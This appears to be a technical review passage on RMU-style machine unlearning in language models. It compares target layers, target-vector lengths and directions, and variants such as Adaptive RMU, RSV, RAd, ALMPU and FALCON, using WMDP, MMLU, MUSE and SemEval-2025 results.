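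| Model | Mean biology score, layers 3–10 | Mean biology score, layers 11–31 | Layers that meet the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 40.1 | 38.1 | 7, 9, 13, 14, 19 |
| Llama-3-8B | 39.0 | 56.9 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.8 | 47.9 | 5, 6, 7, 17 |

Layer 7 is the only layer that passes in all three models, and it also passes in Zephyr-7B. Li and colleagues had already picked it for RMU, so these results support keeping layer 7 more than they support choosing the layer freely.

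Dang and colleagues' conclusion that early layers clearly work better holds for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, but not fully for Yi-6B. In that model, the deeper range had a slightly better mean on biology and contains three of the five good layers.

A layer can also suit one subject and not the other. At layers 3 and 4 of Mistral-7B, biology fell below 29% while cyber stayed near 42%. At layers 22 and 23, cyber fell below 28% while biology stayed at 52%. Both subjects used the same target layer and the same $\beta$, so the scaling did not remove the difference. Someone who tests only one subject could easily choose a layer that fails on the other.

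At layer 31 the method had almost no effect in any of the three models, and Yi-6B's biology score stayed at 64.8%. If training had moved every activation there to one point, the model could not have told the questions apart, and its score would have dropped to about 25%. So either training never brought the activations to the target, or it moved them on scientific papers but not on exam questions. Setting the target to five times the activation's length solved neither problem.

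All of these models have six to eight billion weights. Dang and colleagues attribute this to limited computing resources. Li and colleagues' good results on Mixtral-8x7B and Yi-34B came from the original RMU with a $c$ chosen for each model, so they are not evidence about norm scaling.

### How sharply the result depends on the target length

The clearest measurements of RMU's sensitivity to $c$ come from a different kind of text, news articles. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* uses the news part of the MUSE unlearning benchmark, where the aim is to make a model forget particular BBC articles. The experiments start from a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on BBC news and apply RMU at layer 7 with $\alpha$ = 1,200, using Wikitext as the retain set.

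The scores below measure, from 0 to 100, how much the model's output overlaps with the correct text. For the knowledge scores, the model answers questions about articles it should forget or about other news it should keep. For verbatim recall, it continues an article from its opening words.

| $c$ | Knowledge of articles to forget | Knowledge of other news | Verbatim recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.2 | 64.2 | 57.2 |
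| 100 | 65.5 | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| 120 | 64.1 | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| 130 | 56.2 | 49.0 | 54.1 |
| 140 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 53.9 |
| 150 | 13.7 | 18.0 | 49.2 |

Raising $c$ by 7%, from 140 to 150, cut the model's knowledge of the forget-set articles from 43.2 to 13.7. The group calls the model under-unlearned at 140 and over-unlearned at 150. A finer search between these values would probably not help, because the knowledge that the model should keep also fell. At $c$ = 100, the model had forgotten nothing from the forget set but had already lost 9 points on other news. The retain set explains that loss better than the value of $c$ does, because training protected the model's activations on Wikipedia articles, while the test of what it kept used news.

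Verbatim recall barely changed until the last step, even as answers to questions got much worse. Testing whether a model can reproduce articles would therefore give a very different impression of RMU from testing its knowledge of them.

This experiment did not test Adaptive RMU, but the steepness matters there too. Each step in Dang and colleagues' search over $\beta$ lengthened the target by at least half. If a model responds as sharply as this one did, such a search can jump from almost no forgetting to a ruined model. Zephyr-7B is less sensitive on WMDP, where results changed little between $\beta$ = 3 and $\beta$ = 5.

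### When the forget and retain texts are hard to separate

WMDP suits RMU because its forget set contains specialised papers and code, which differ greatly from the Wikipedia articles in the retain set. Dang and colleagues also tried Adaptive RMU on more ordinary knowledge, using forget sets from Li and colleagues for three fields of MMLU: economics (high school microeconomics and macroeconomics), law (international and professional) and physics (high school and college). The model was Zephyr-7B, and the retain set was again Wikitext.

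The method forgot the chosen subjects and much else. These are the results for four of the target layers:

| Target layer | Economics | Law | Physics | Remaining MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.0 | 55.6 | 38.5 | 58.9 |
| 6 | 23.4 | 24.5 | 27.2 | 45.2 |
| 7 | 27.0 | 26.4 | 23.8 | 39.4 |
| 19 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 26.9 | 57.7 |
| 21 | 21.4 | 24.6 | 21.6 | 30.3 |

Removing the WMDP subjects at layer 7 had lowered MMLU by 3.1 points, but removing the three fields there lowered accuracy on the remaining subjects by 19.5 points. Unlearning at eight of the 29 layers brought accuracy on all three fields below 30%. Of those eight, layer 6 did the least damage, lowering accuracy on the other subjects by 13.7 points, and layer 21 did the most, leaving the model little better than guessing. Unlearning at layer 19 preserved the other subjects but removed only physics.

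Dang and colleagues call this excessive unlearning but do not explain it. A likely reason is that texts on economics or law share most of their vocabulary and reasoning with texts on history, politics and business. The forget term pushes all of this shared material towards the random vector, and Wikitext may not protect the same material when it appears in an exam question. Keeping $\beta$ = 5 and $\alpha$ = 1,200 from the WMDP experiments may have made the problem worse. Whatever the cause, a small drop on MMLU after removing virology is a poor guide to the drop after removing a subject from the ordinary curriculum.

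With RMU, Li and colleagues' harmless biology and computing texts worked less well as retain sets than Wikitext, even though texts from the same field as the forget set should help the model keep harmless knowledge of that field. Dang and colleagues tested the same texts with Adaptive RMU at every layer of Zephyr-7B.

The method almost stopped working, with the biology score staying at 62% or more at 26 of the 29 target layers. The score fell at the other three, but the model's general knowledge also dropped sharply, with MMLU at 30.1% for layer 6, 38.3% for layer 8 and 29.3% for layer 10. Layer 7 came closest to success. Its cyber score fell from 43.5% to 33.3% while MMLU stayed at 57.6%, but its biology score fell only from 63.7% to 62.6%.

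The loss helps explain this outcome. At an early layer, for example, the word "virus" has similar activations in a paper that the model should forget and in one that it should keep. The forget term pulls these activations towards the random vector, while the retain term holds them at their original values. With $\alpha$ = 1,200, the retain term usually outweighs the forget term.

Dang and colleagues measured how similar the texts are by counting n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. They drew 1,000 documents from each set and computed what share of a retain document's n-grams also occurs in a forget document, on average over the pairs:

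| Subject | Single words or tokens | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20.8% | 5.5% |
| Cyber | 27.5% | 12.3% |

Dang and colleagues conclude that the overlap makes the two sets less distinct and unlearning harder. That is plausible, but the figures alone don't establish it. Any two English texts share words such as "the" and "of", and the paper doesn't report the overlap between the forget sets and Wikitext for comparison. Cyber also has the higher overlap, yet it was the subject that the model partly forgot at layer 7.

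The experiment also kept $\alpha$ at the value chosen for Wikitext. Retain texts that resemble the forget set oppose unlearning much more strongly, so a smaller $\alpha$ might have given a compromise between forgetting and retention. The experiment did not test this, but its results show that $\alpha$ and the retain text have to be chosen together, even with Adaptive RMU's scaling.

### Hazardous knowledge and toxic language

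*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* tests the two methods outside the group that proposed Adaptive RMU. It uses four models with seven to eight billion weights and two aims, removing the hazardous knowledge in WMDP and reducing toxic language. To combine forgetting and retention in one number, it multiplies two quantities:

$$S = \bar U\,\bar R, \qquad \bar R = \frac{R - 0.25}{0.75}$$

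$R$ is the MMLU accuracy, so $\bar R$ is 0 for a model that guesses or does worse and 1 for a perfect one. $\bar U$ measures forgetting. For WMDP it applies a similar correction for guessing, and for toxicity it is 1 minus the toxicity score.

A good result on this scale is far below 1, because unlearning is not supposed to raise MMLU. If the correction for WMDP has the same form as the one for MMLU, the original Zephyr-7B would score 0.27, and a version that forgot everything hazardous without losing any MMLU accuracy would score 0.44. Dang and colleagues' results at layer 7 give 0.40 for both RMU and Adaptive RMU ($\beta$ = 5), because Adaptive RMU's extra forgetting is offset by its extra damage to MMLU accuracy.

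These are the scores that the study reports for its own runs:

| Aim | Model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| WMDP | Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| WMDP | Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Toxicity | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
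| Toxicity | Mistral-7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Toxicity | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Toxicity | Olmo3-7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

On WMDP, RMU produced a clear improvement only on Mistral-7B, and Adaptive RMU produced a small one only on Llama-3.1-8B. Neither method was useful on Qwen2.5-7B or Olmo3-7B.

The 0.00 for Adaptive RMU on Mistral-7B means that the model's performance on general knowledge fell to chance. Dang and colleagues' run on Mistral-7B at layer 7 would score 0.40 on the same scale, so the method can work on this model. The study that reported the zero does not state the $c$, $\beta$ or target layers of its baselines, and it trained for two passes through the data, whereas Dang and colleagues stopped after 500 steps. Any of these could account for the collapse. The zero is therefore weak evidence against norm scaling, but it does weaken the case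 that scaling removes the need to tune each model.

The toxicity results are more consistent. The forget set consisted of toxic sentences, and the test measured how often a classifier judged the model's continuations of difficult prompts to be toxic. On all four models, neither method raised this rate above that of the original model, and Adaptive RMU's rate was slightly lower than RMU's.

The study's explanation is that models represent toxicity differently from facts. It trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to recognise toxic text from the activations at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Each probe gives a direction that separates toxic from harmless text, and for most pairs of layers the cosine similarity between these directions was below 0.5. RMU pushes activations towards one vector at one layer, so it cannot follow a feature whose direction changes with depth. The study's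 own method for toxicity trains nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the model, and makes the last token's activation at each layer perpendicular to that layer's toxicity direction. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.09.

For WMDP, the study's method replaces both squared distances in the RMU loss with one minus the cosine similarity. The target's length then has no effect, so there is no $c$ or $\beta$ to choose. The method scored best on three of the four models but left Llama-3.1-8B unusable. It also adjusts $\alpha$ during training, and the study does not test the two changes separately on WMDP, so these results do not establish that direction matters more than length.

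The procedure for adjusting $\alpha$ moves it in whatever direction lowers the total loss, which includes $\alpha$ times a penalty that is never negative. For a given model, reducing $\alpha$ therefore lowers the loss, even though it weakens the protection of general knowledge. This may have happened to Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP. In the toxicity runs, the same procedure ended with an $\alpha$ of 78 for Mistral-7B and 0.41 for Olmo3-7B, a 190-fold difference between two models of about the same size.

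## Choosing which layers to target and which weights to train

Layer 7 has so far been the safest place to apply RMU, but that setting combines several choices. RMU ties the choice of which layers to train to the target layer, where the loss compares activations, although the loss does not require this. A user can also apply a forget term at several target layers instead of one.

Later work often copies these choices without testing them. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) lists the target layer and the trained layers as separate settings, but all its RMU runs target layer 7 and train layers 5 to 7. The runs differ only in the target vector's length, the loss weights and the learning rate. The RMU baselines in *REVS* also use these layers.

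### How a loss at one layer changes the weights before it

Let $h_\ell$ be the activations of all tokens after layer $\ell$, $f_\ell$ the output that the layer adds, and $W_\ell$ its weights:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1};\,W_\ell)$$

With layer 7 as the target, $h_7 = h_4 + f_5 + f_6 + f_7$. Changing $W_7$ affects only the last term. Changing $W_5$ affects $f_5$ and, through it, the inputs of layers 6 and 7. The chain rule combines these effects:

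$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_5} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_7}\,(I + J_7)\,(I + J_6)\,\frac{\partial f_5}{\partial W_5}$$

$J_6$ and $J_7$ describe how the outputs of layers 6 and 7 respond to small changes in their inputs. The identity matrix $I$ comes from the addition in the first formula, and it lets the gradient reach layer 5 even when $J_6$ and $J_7$ are small.

The layers before layer 5 would also have gradients, but RMU freezes their weights. The weights after layer 7 are not used to compute $h_7$, so their gradient is zero. Targeting layer 7 but training only layers 8 to 10 therefore leaves the model unchanged.

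This also explains why RMU needs only one retain term. The later layers receive only $h_7$, so if $h_7$ for a text matches the original model's, the output on that text is unchanged. The drawback is that any hazardous knowledge stored in the later weights stays in the model.

Some methods train fewer weights. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) updates only the target layer, and *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) trains only the down-projection, the last matrix in a layer's MLP. With RMU's loss, training a single down-projection at the target layer would be an ordinary least squares problem, which has no bad local minima. The matrix's inputs would be fixed, so the activation would depend linearly on the trained weights and both loss terms would be quadratic in them. But this one matrix would have to cancel everything the earlier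 layers had added to the activation. Both papers also change the target vector, so their results don't show how many layers RMU needs to train.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* separates the choices most clearly, since it tuned the target layer and the trained layers independently. It aims to make a model less sure of easy questions so that a probe can learn to recognise uncertainty from the activations. In a small experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, RMU lowered the calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.230 to 0.172. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly, lowered it to 0.077. The paper does not report which layers it chose for RMU, so it does not show whether tuning them independently helps.

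Dang and colleagues' layer-by-layer runs can't settle this either, because they moved the trained layers together with the target layer.

### The SemEval-2025 search over layers

The largest search over layers outside that group comes from a competition on removing personal and factual information. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, describe how they fine-tuned two OLMo models, with one and seven billion weights, to memorise invented stories, invented biographies with details such as phone numbers, and real Wikipedia biographies. Teams had to make the models forget about half of the documents and keep the rest. The final score is the mean of three numbers between 0 and 1:

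- The task aggregate combines 12 tests of whether the model can complete the documents and answer questions about them. It is a harmonic mean, so one bad result lowers it sharply.
- The membership score measures whether an attacker can use the model's loss to tell forgotten biographies from similar ones that it never saw. It equals $1 - 2\,|\text{AUC} - 0.5|$, where AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a forgotten biography above an unseen one.
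- The third number is MMLU accuracy.

*Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, by Arjun Dosajh and Mihika Sanghi, used Adaptive RMU. They tried all 14 sets of three consecutive layers in the smaller model, whose 16 layers they number from 0. These are seven of the results:

| Layers | Task aggregate | Membership score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.547 | 0.062 | 0.244 | 0.284 |
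| 5–7 | 0.637 | 0.357 | 0.262 | 0.419 |
| 8–10 | 0.631 | 0.362 | 0.265 | 0.419 |
| 10–12 | 0.282 | 0.279 | 0.243 | 0.268 |
| 11–13 | 0.582 | 0.489 | 0.254 | 0.442 |
| 12–14 | 0.565 | 0.835 | 0.261 | 0.554 |
| 13–15 | 0.538 | 0.747 | 0.258 | 0.515 |

Layers 12 to 14 did best, and Dosajh and Sanghi conclude that factual details are easier to remove from late layers, whereas earlier work had removed hazardous knowledge from early ones. The table gives this conclusion only limited support, because the advantage of the late layers comes entirely from the membership score. Layers 5 to 7 have the best task aggregate, and MMLU accuracy is at chance for every choice of layers because the model was already close to chance before unlearning.

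A low membership score can also mean that the model forgot too much. If its loss on a forgotten biography is unusually high, an attacker can use that loss to recognise the biography. Disturbing an early layer might well have this effect, but the results don't show whether the early layers failed because of too much forgetting or too little.

Chance may also have played a part. Moving from layers 9–11 to 10–12 lowered the final score from 0.437 to 0.268, a bigger change than the gap between the top-scoring set and the best set outside the last two rows. The results for the two late sets are at least consistent with each other.

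Dosajh and Sanghi ran their experiments only on the smaller model. For the larger one, which has 32 layers, they used layers 24 to 26, which start at the same relative depth. The entry came fourth on both official leaderboards:

| Model | Entry | Task aggregate | Membership score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Adaptive RMU | 0.412 | 0.793 | 0.250 | 0.485 |
| OLMo-1B | Winner | 0.964 | 0.857 | 0.242 | 0.688 |
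| OLMo-7B | Adaptive RMU | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 |
| OLMo-7B | Winner | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |

The high membership score that motivated the choice of late layers did not carry over to the larger model, where the official score was 0.256. Dosajh and Sanghi's paper reports 0.872 for that model, but this would make the final score 0.581. The same row lists a final score of 0.376, which is consistent with 0.256.

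The task aggregate was low mainly because the larger model lost documents it should have kept. Its forgetting score on questions about the invented biographies was 1.000, but it answered only 16.7% of the questions about biographies in the retain set. Its MMLU accuracy barely fell, from 0.494 to 0.485. The method protected general knowledge but hardly distinguished one invented person from another, even though the team had replaced Wikitext with the competition's retain set.

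### Tian and Zhou's selection of attention heads

Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, presented at AAAI 2026, criticise RMU for choosing its layer by results, without any theory of where to intervene. They also argue that changing one layer leaves other parts of the model open to fine-tuning attacks. Their method, ALMPU, looks for the attention heads that matter most for the hazardous subject. Attention heads are the parallel units through which a layer moves information between tokens. The selection works as follows:

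1. Freeze the model and give each head a vector $A$ of scaling factors, starting close to zero. The head's output $z$ becomes $(1 + A)\odot z$, where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry.
2. Train only these factors, so that the model predicts the forget set better. A penalty on their absolute values keeps most of them small.
3. Score each head by the Euclidean length of its $A$, and keep the $K$ heads with the highest scores.

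In Zephyr-7B, the high scores cluster in layers 5 to 9. This is only limited evidence for RMU's usual layer, because the rule finds heads that, when amplified, help the model predict virology papers. A head that helps with any scientific English would also score well, since the rule doesn't compare the forget set with the retain set.

Unlearning then alternates between two stages. In the first, ALMPU updates the model's weights with the RMU loss at a fixed target layer. In the second, it freezes the weights and adds a trainable vector $\delta$ to the output of each selected head. It trains these vectors to bring the model's predictions on forget-set text back to those of the original model:

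$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{head}} = \lambda_1\,\text{MSE}\big(p_\theta(y\mid x_f),\; p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x_f)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum \lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

Here $p_\theta$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the predictions of the current and the original model, and MSE is their mean squared difference. The second stage simulates an attacker who tries to restore the knowledge. The aim is to train the weights so that the forgetting survives such attempts.

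For that to work, the perturbations must be present while the weights are trained. Yet Tian and Zhou write that the first stage does not involve them, in which case they could not affect the weights. Even if the code does include them, a perturbation in layer 8 or 9 cannot change an activation at layer 7, so the RMU loss there would not change. The selection rule also does not answer the question Tian and Zhou raise about RMU, since the target layer stays the same.

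Their results are still better than RMU's against an attacker who has text on the removed subject. The table converts their reported scores, which are 100% minus the accuracy on WMDP biology, back to accuracy. The original model scored 64.6%.

| Fine-tuning after unlearning | RMU | ALMPU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1 | 29.9 |
| 5 forget-set samples | 40.8 | 29.1 |
| 10 forget-set samples | 48.4 | 33.3 |
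| 20 forget-set samples | 61.8 | 45.4 |
| 50 forget-set samples | 63.9 | 57.8 |
| 10 Wikitext samples | 29.9 | 30.5 |
| 500 Wikitext samples | 31.5 | 31.9 |

ALMPU slows relearning but doesn't prevent it. A model unlearned with ALMPU needed about 30 samples to reach the accuracy that an RMU model reached with 10. After 50 samples, the ALMPU model had regained about 80% of its lost accuracy, compared with 98% for the RMU model.

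The threat of fine-tuning on unrelated text motivated the paper, but ALMPU shows no gain here because RMU was already stable. The weak method was Negative Preference Optimization, which trains the model to give forget-set text a lower probability. Its accuracy rose to 60.2% after fine-tuning on 500 Wikitext samples. But Wikitext was also part of the retain set, so the unlearned models should already have handled it much as the original did, leaving fine-tuning little to change. Unrelated text from another source would be a harder test.

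A comparison of different heads shows what the selection contributes. Tian and Zhou drew all the heads for this comparison from RMU's layer:

| Perturbed heads | Before fine-tuning | After 25 samples | After 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the rule | 29.9 | 46.6 | 57.8 |
| Random quarter | 30.8 | 54.9 | 61.8 |
| All heads | 36.1 | 45.2 | 56.9 |

Perturbing every head made the model slightly more resistant than perturbing only the selected ones, but the selection rule improved initial forgetting by 6.2 points. Tian and Zhou report no MMLU scores, so ALMPU may have reduced the model's general knowledge in making it resistant.

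### Mutual information and causal mediation

FALCON uses a measurement to choose the target layer itself. As Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FALCON*, explain, the method looks for the layer where forget-set and retain-set activations have the least mutual information. If $F$ and $R$ are the two sets of activations and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the mutual information is

$$I(F;R) = H(F) + H(R) - H(F,R)$$

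Mutual information is zero if knowing one set of activations tells you nothing about the other. To estimate it, FALCON first compresses the activations to the directions that hold 95% of their variance, then estimates their probability density. To choose a layer for unlearning two subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity, it adds each subject's mutual information with the retain set to a weighted term for the mutual information between the subjects, and picks the layer with the lowest total.

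The definition is flawed because mutual information applies to paired observations, such as the height and weight of the same person, and a virology paper has no natural partner among Wikipedia articles. If the program pairs texts at random, the true mutual information is zero at every layer, and any differences between layers come from estimation error. The formula also conflicts with the goal of Hu and colleagues, who want a layer where the hazardous subjects overlap strongly so that one update affects both. Minimizing the total with a positive weight on that overlap favours layers where they overlap less.

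The estimate may still be useful as a rough guide. In Mistral-7B, Hu and colleagues found that the gradients of the forget and retain losses were close to perpendicular at the layers with the lowest values. At the layers with the highest values, the gradients often pointed in opposing directions, so reducing one loss tended to increase the other. But the low values are mostly in early layers, and any quantity that grows with depth might have separated the layers just as well.

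FALCON trains only the chosen layer and outperforms RMU on three models:

| Model | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 34.5 | 28.9 | 57.4 |
| | FALCON | 26.7 | 25.3 | 57.4 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | RMU | 50.8 | 33.5 | 59.6 |
| | FALCON | 27.7 | 25.3 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | RMU | 31.1 | 25.5 | 57.4 |
| | FALCON | 28.0 | 24.3 | 57.9 |

The layer choice can't explain this advantage. Hu and colleagues used layer 7 for their RMU baseline, which Li and colleagues had already found by searching, and they report that the mutual information rule also selected layer 7. FALCON also differs from RMU in its forget loss, target direction and optimizer, and it removes conflicts between the two gradients. When Hu and colleagues replaced FALCON's forget loss with a squared distance like RMU's on Yi-6B-Chat, the overall WMDP score was 50.7%, almost the same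 as the original model's 51.0%. They did not run FALCON at a layer that the rule had rejected, which would have tested the rule directly.

Another SemEval team, SHA256, chose layers using a different measurement, causal mediation analysis, which changes a model's internal activations and measures the effect on the output. The analysis pointed to the first five layers, almost the opposite end of the model from Dosajh and Sanghi's choice. Ramakrishna and colleagues report that SHA256 came second on the smaller model, with a score of 0.652. On the larger model it scored 0.711, higher than the winner, but they disqualified it because its MMLU accuracy had fallen to 0.275, below the required 0.371. SHA256 trained on the model's predictions instead of steering its activations, so its results don't show that early layers would have suited Adaptive RMU better.

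### Several target layers at once

If RMU's forget term were summed over several target layers, the terms for deep layers would dominate because activation norms grow with depth. The imbalance would be worse with Adaptive RMU, whose targets grow with the norm. Dividing each term by the squared original norm would correct the imbalance, and a loss based on cosine similarity avoids the problem.

It's also unclear how much the extra targets would add in normal use. If layer 7 already produces nearly the same vector for every forget-set token, little information reaches the later layers for the extra targets to remove. They might matter if an attacker repairs the first target layer, since the later layers' weights would still be altered.

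Direct evidence is scarce. The nine-layer method in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* reduced toxicity where RMU did not, but it also changed the target direction. *MLLMEraser* (2025) reports a cleaner comparison for a different technique, which adds a vector to the activations of an image-and-text model as it runs, with no training. Steering all 32 layers worked better than steering only the first or last 16, but it also gives a stronger total push, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the layers have to act together.

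### Selection rules compared with a plain search

A rule for selecting the target layer could save many training runs. On a 32-layer model, trying every target layer from 3 to 31 takes 29 runs, while a rule needs some measurements and one run. A fair comparison would use the other 28 runs to tune the remaining settings at the layer the rule selects, then compare the resulting model with the best one from the layer search on held-out questions.

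None of the rules above has been tested that way. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) could serve as a model for such a test, although it compares whole unlearning methods rather than ways of choosing a layer. It tuned each method with a separate automatic search of 300 to 500 trials, using about the same amount of computation per trial. Hu and colleagues tuned RMU over four training lengths and seven learning rates, but only at layer 7.

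Plain searches also have weaknesses. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) ran a grid search for RMU on Llama-3-8B, with target layers from 3 to 17 and several training lengths, and settled on layer 3. This was the lowest layer tested, so a better setting may lie outside the range. Adaptive RMU, by contrast, had worked well at layers 5 to 7 of the same model. Most combinations in the grid either did nothing or badly damaged the model, which suggests that choosing the right layer helps little unless the other settings are also suitable.

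Those other settings can also distort the search. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) analysed RMU's gradients at the 11th, 22nd and 33rd layers, found the deepest one unstable, and recommends middle layers by default. However, it used steering coefficients of only 0, 1 and 5. Target vectors this short had already failed in the deeper layers of Zephyr-7B, so the recommendation may reflect the small coefficients as much as the depth of the layer.

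Selection rules might save training runs, but so far none has been shown to find a better target layer than a search does. Even with a good rule, researchers would still need to test neighbouring layers. Adaptive RMU worked at layers 7 and 9 of Yi-6B but failed at layer 8, which a measure that changes smoothly with depth would not have predicted.

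## Changing the direction of the target

The target has a layer, a length and a direction, and the unit vector $u$ sets the direction. Li and colleagues replaced their "novice-like" direction with a random one. Later methods draw $u$ differently, add it to the activation, return to a meaningful direction, or weight its entries individually.

### How random RMU's vector is

RMU draws each entry of $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 (*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*) and then divides the vector by its length. Every entry is therefore positive, so any two draws are similar.

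Let $x$ and $y$ be two draws before the division, each with $d$ entries. An entry averages 1/2 and its square averages 1/3. The dot product adds up $d$ products of independent entries, each averaging 1/4, and each squared length adds up $d$ squares. For large $d$ this gives

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert} \approx \frac{d/4}{d/3} = \frac{3}{4}$$

Zephyr-7B's vectors have 4,096 entries to average over, so the cosine between two runs' random vectors typically differs from 0.75 by only about 0.005. The same calculation gives a cosine of 0.87 between $u$ and the diagonal, the direction in which all entries are equal. About three quarters of the target's squared length therefore lies along the diagonal in every run, and repeating an RMU run with a new random vector pushes the activations in mostly the same direction.

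This shared part would matter less in a model like GPT-J, whose layers subtract the average of a vector's entries before using the vector. Llama and Mistral models don't subtract the average.

To draw a direction uniformly from the sphere, a program can sample each entry from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero and then normalize. Positive and negative products now cancel in the dot product. The cosine of two draws averages zero, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 for Zephyr-7B. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, a paper from the group behind Adaptive RMU, give a bound for the cosine between such a vector and any fixed unit vector $\lambda$:

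$$P\big(|u\cdot\lambda| \le \epsilon\big) \;\ge\; 1 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

With 4,096 entries, the cosine stays within 0.05 of zero at least 98.8% of the time. Dang and colleagues conclude that a random target is unlikely to align by chance with the model's direction for a concept such as truthfulness. But the bound does not apply to the way RMU itself draws $u$. If a concept's direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the diagonal, its cosine with almost every $u$ that RMU draws is about 0.087, more than five times the typical value for a vector drawn from the sphere.

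### Adding a vector to the original activation

Random Steering Vector (RSV), a variant in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, keeps the original activation in the target and adds a random unit vector $\varepsilon$ with Gaussian entries:

$$\text{target} = h^{\text{orig}} + c\,\varepsilon$$

Representational Addition (RAd), from *Beyond forgetting*, uses the same formula but allows any unit vector in place of $\varepsilon$, including one that stands for a concept.

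RMU asks training to move every forget-set token to the same point. Under RSV and RAd, all tokens shift by the same amount, so the differences between them survive. The information about the question is still in the activation, but the added vector swamps it. On WMDP questions, Dang and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.11 between Zephyr-7B's activations before and after RAd. If the added vector is perpendicular to the original, it must be about nine times as long, which leaves the original with roughly 1% of the squared length. (They measured the MLP's output in layer 7, averaged over a text's tokens, so a token's full vector keeps more of the original.)

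At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, RSV and RMU are hard to tell apart. These are the percentages that *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* reports:

| Method | WMDP average | MMLU | Perturbed MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU, $c$ = 6.5 | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| Adaptive RMU, $\beta$ = 3 | 28.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| RSV, $c$ = 10 | 28.4 | 56.6 | 48.8 |

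Perturbed MMLU replaces one wrong answer in each question with a term from the forget set, here the name of the virus that causes COVID-19. This should make the questions easier, since the new option is plainly wrong, and the original model does score slightly higher. The unlearned models do much worse because the term triggers the disturbance in the middle of an ordinary question. RSV's lead over RMU here is small enough that a second training run might erase it. RSV draws the vector differently from RMU and also uses it differently, but their scores barely differ once a search has set $c$.

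Both methods draw the vector once and keep it. Dang and colleagues tested what happens if RAd draws a new one at every training step:

| RAd on Zephyr-7B | WMDP average | MMLU | Cosine with original activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4 | 58.4 | – |
| One fixed random vector | 26.5 | 56.4 | 0.11 |
| New random vector at each step | 53.1 | 58.2 | 0.98 |

The model forgot almost nothing. Their explanation is that successive updates push in unrelated directions and undo each other. The loss shows the same thing exactly. If $\varepsilon$ has length 1 and averages to zero, the forget term averages to

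$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,\lVert h - h^{\text{orig}} - c\,\varepsilon\rVert^2 = \lVert h - h^{\text{orig}}\rVert^2 + c^2$$

Training cannot affect $c^2$, which is a constant. The remaining expression is the same as the retain term, so training now preserves the hazardous knowledge too.

This result depends on how the program draws the vector $u$. Because RMU draws only positive entries, the mean of many draws has length 0.87 and points in the direction where all coordinates are equal. Redrawing $u$ at every step should therefore preserve most of the push on the activations, and RMU should still cause forgetting. A single training run could test this.

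### Removing a direction

Representational Ablation (RAb) is RAd's counterpart, meant to delete a direction from the activation:

$$\text{target} = h^{\text{orig}} - c\,(h^{\text{orig}}\cdot\lambda)\,\lambda$$

With $c$ = 1, this removes exactly the part of the activation along $\lambda$. But Dang and colleagues used values of $c$ between 40 and 120 in most of their Zephyr-7B experiments. At $c$ = 50, the component along $\lambda$ changes sign and becomes 49 times as large, so the name is misleading.

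In their main comparison, RAb with a random vector removed little knowledge, and WMDP accuracy fell only from 54.4% to 50.2%. They attribute this to the random direction being nearly orthogonal to the concept's direction, so that removing it removes nothing related to the concept. The small size of the shift explains the result at least as well. In Zephyr-7B, an activation's component along a random direction is typically 1/64 of the activation's norm, so at $c$ = 50 the shift is only about 0.8 times that norm, compared with nine times for RAd.

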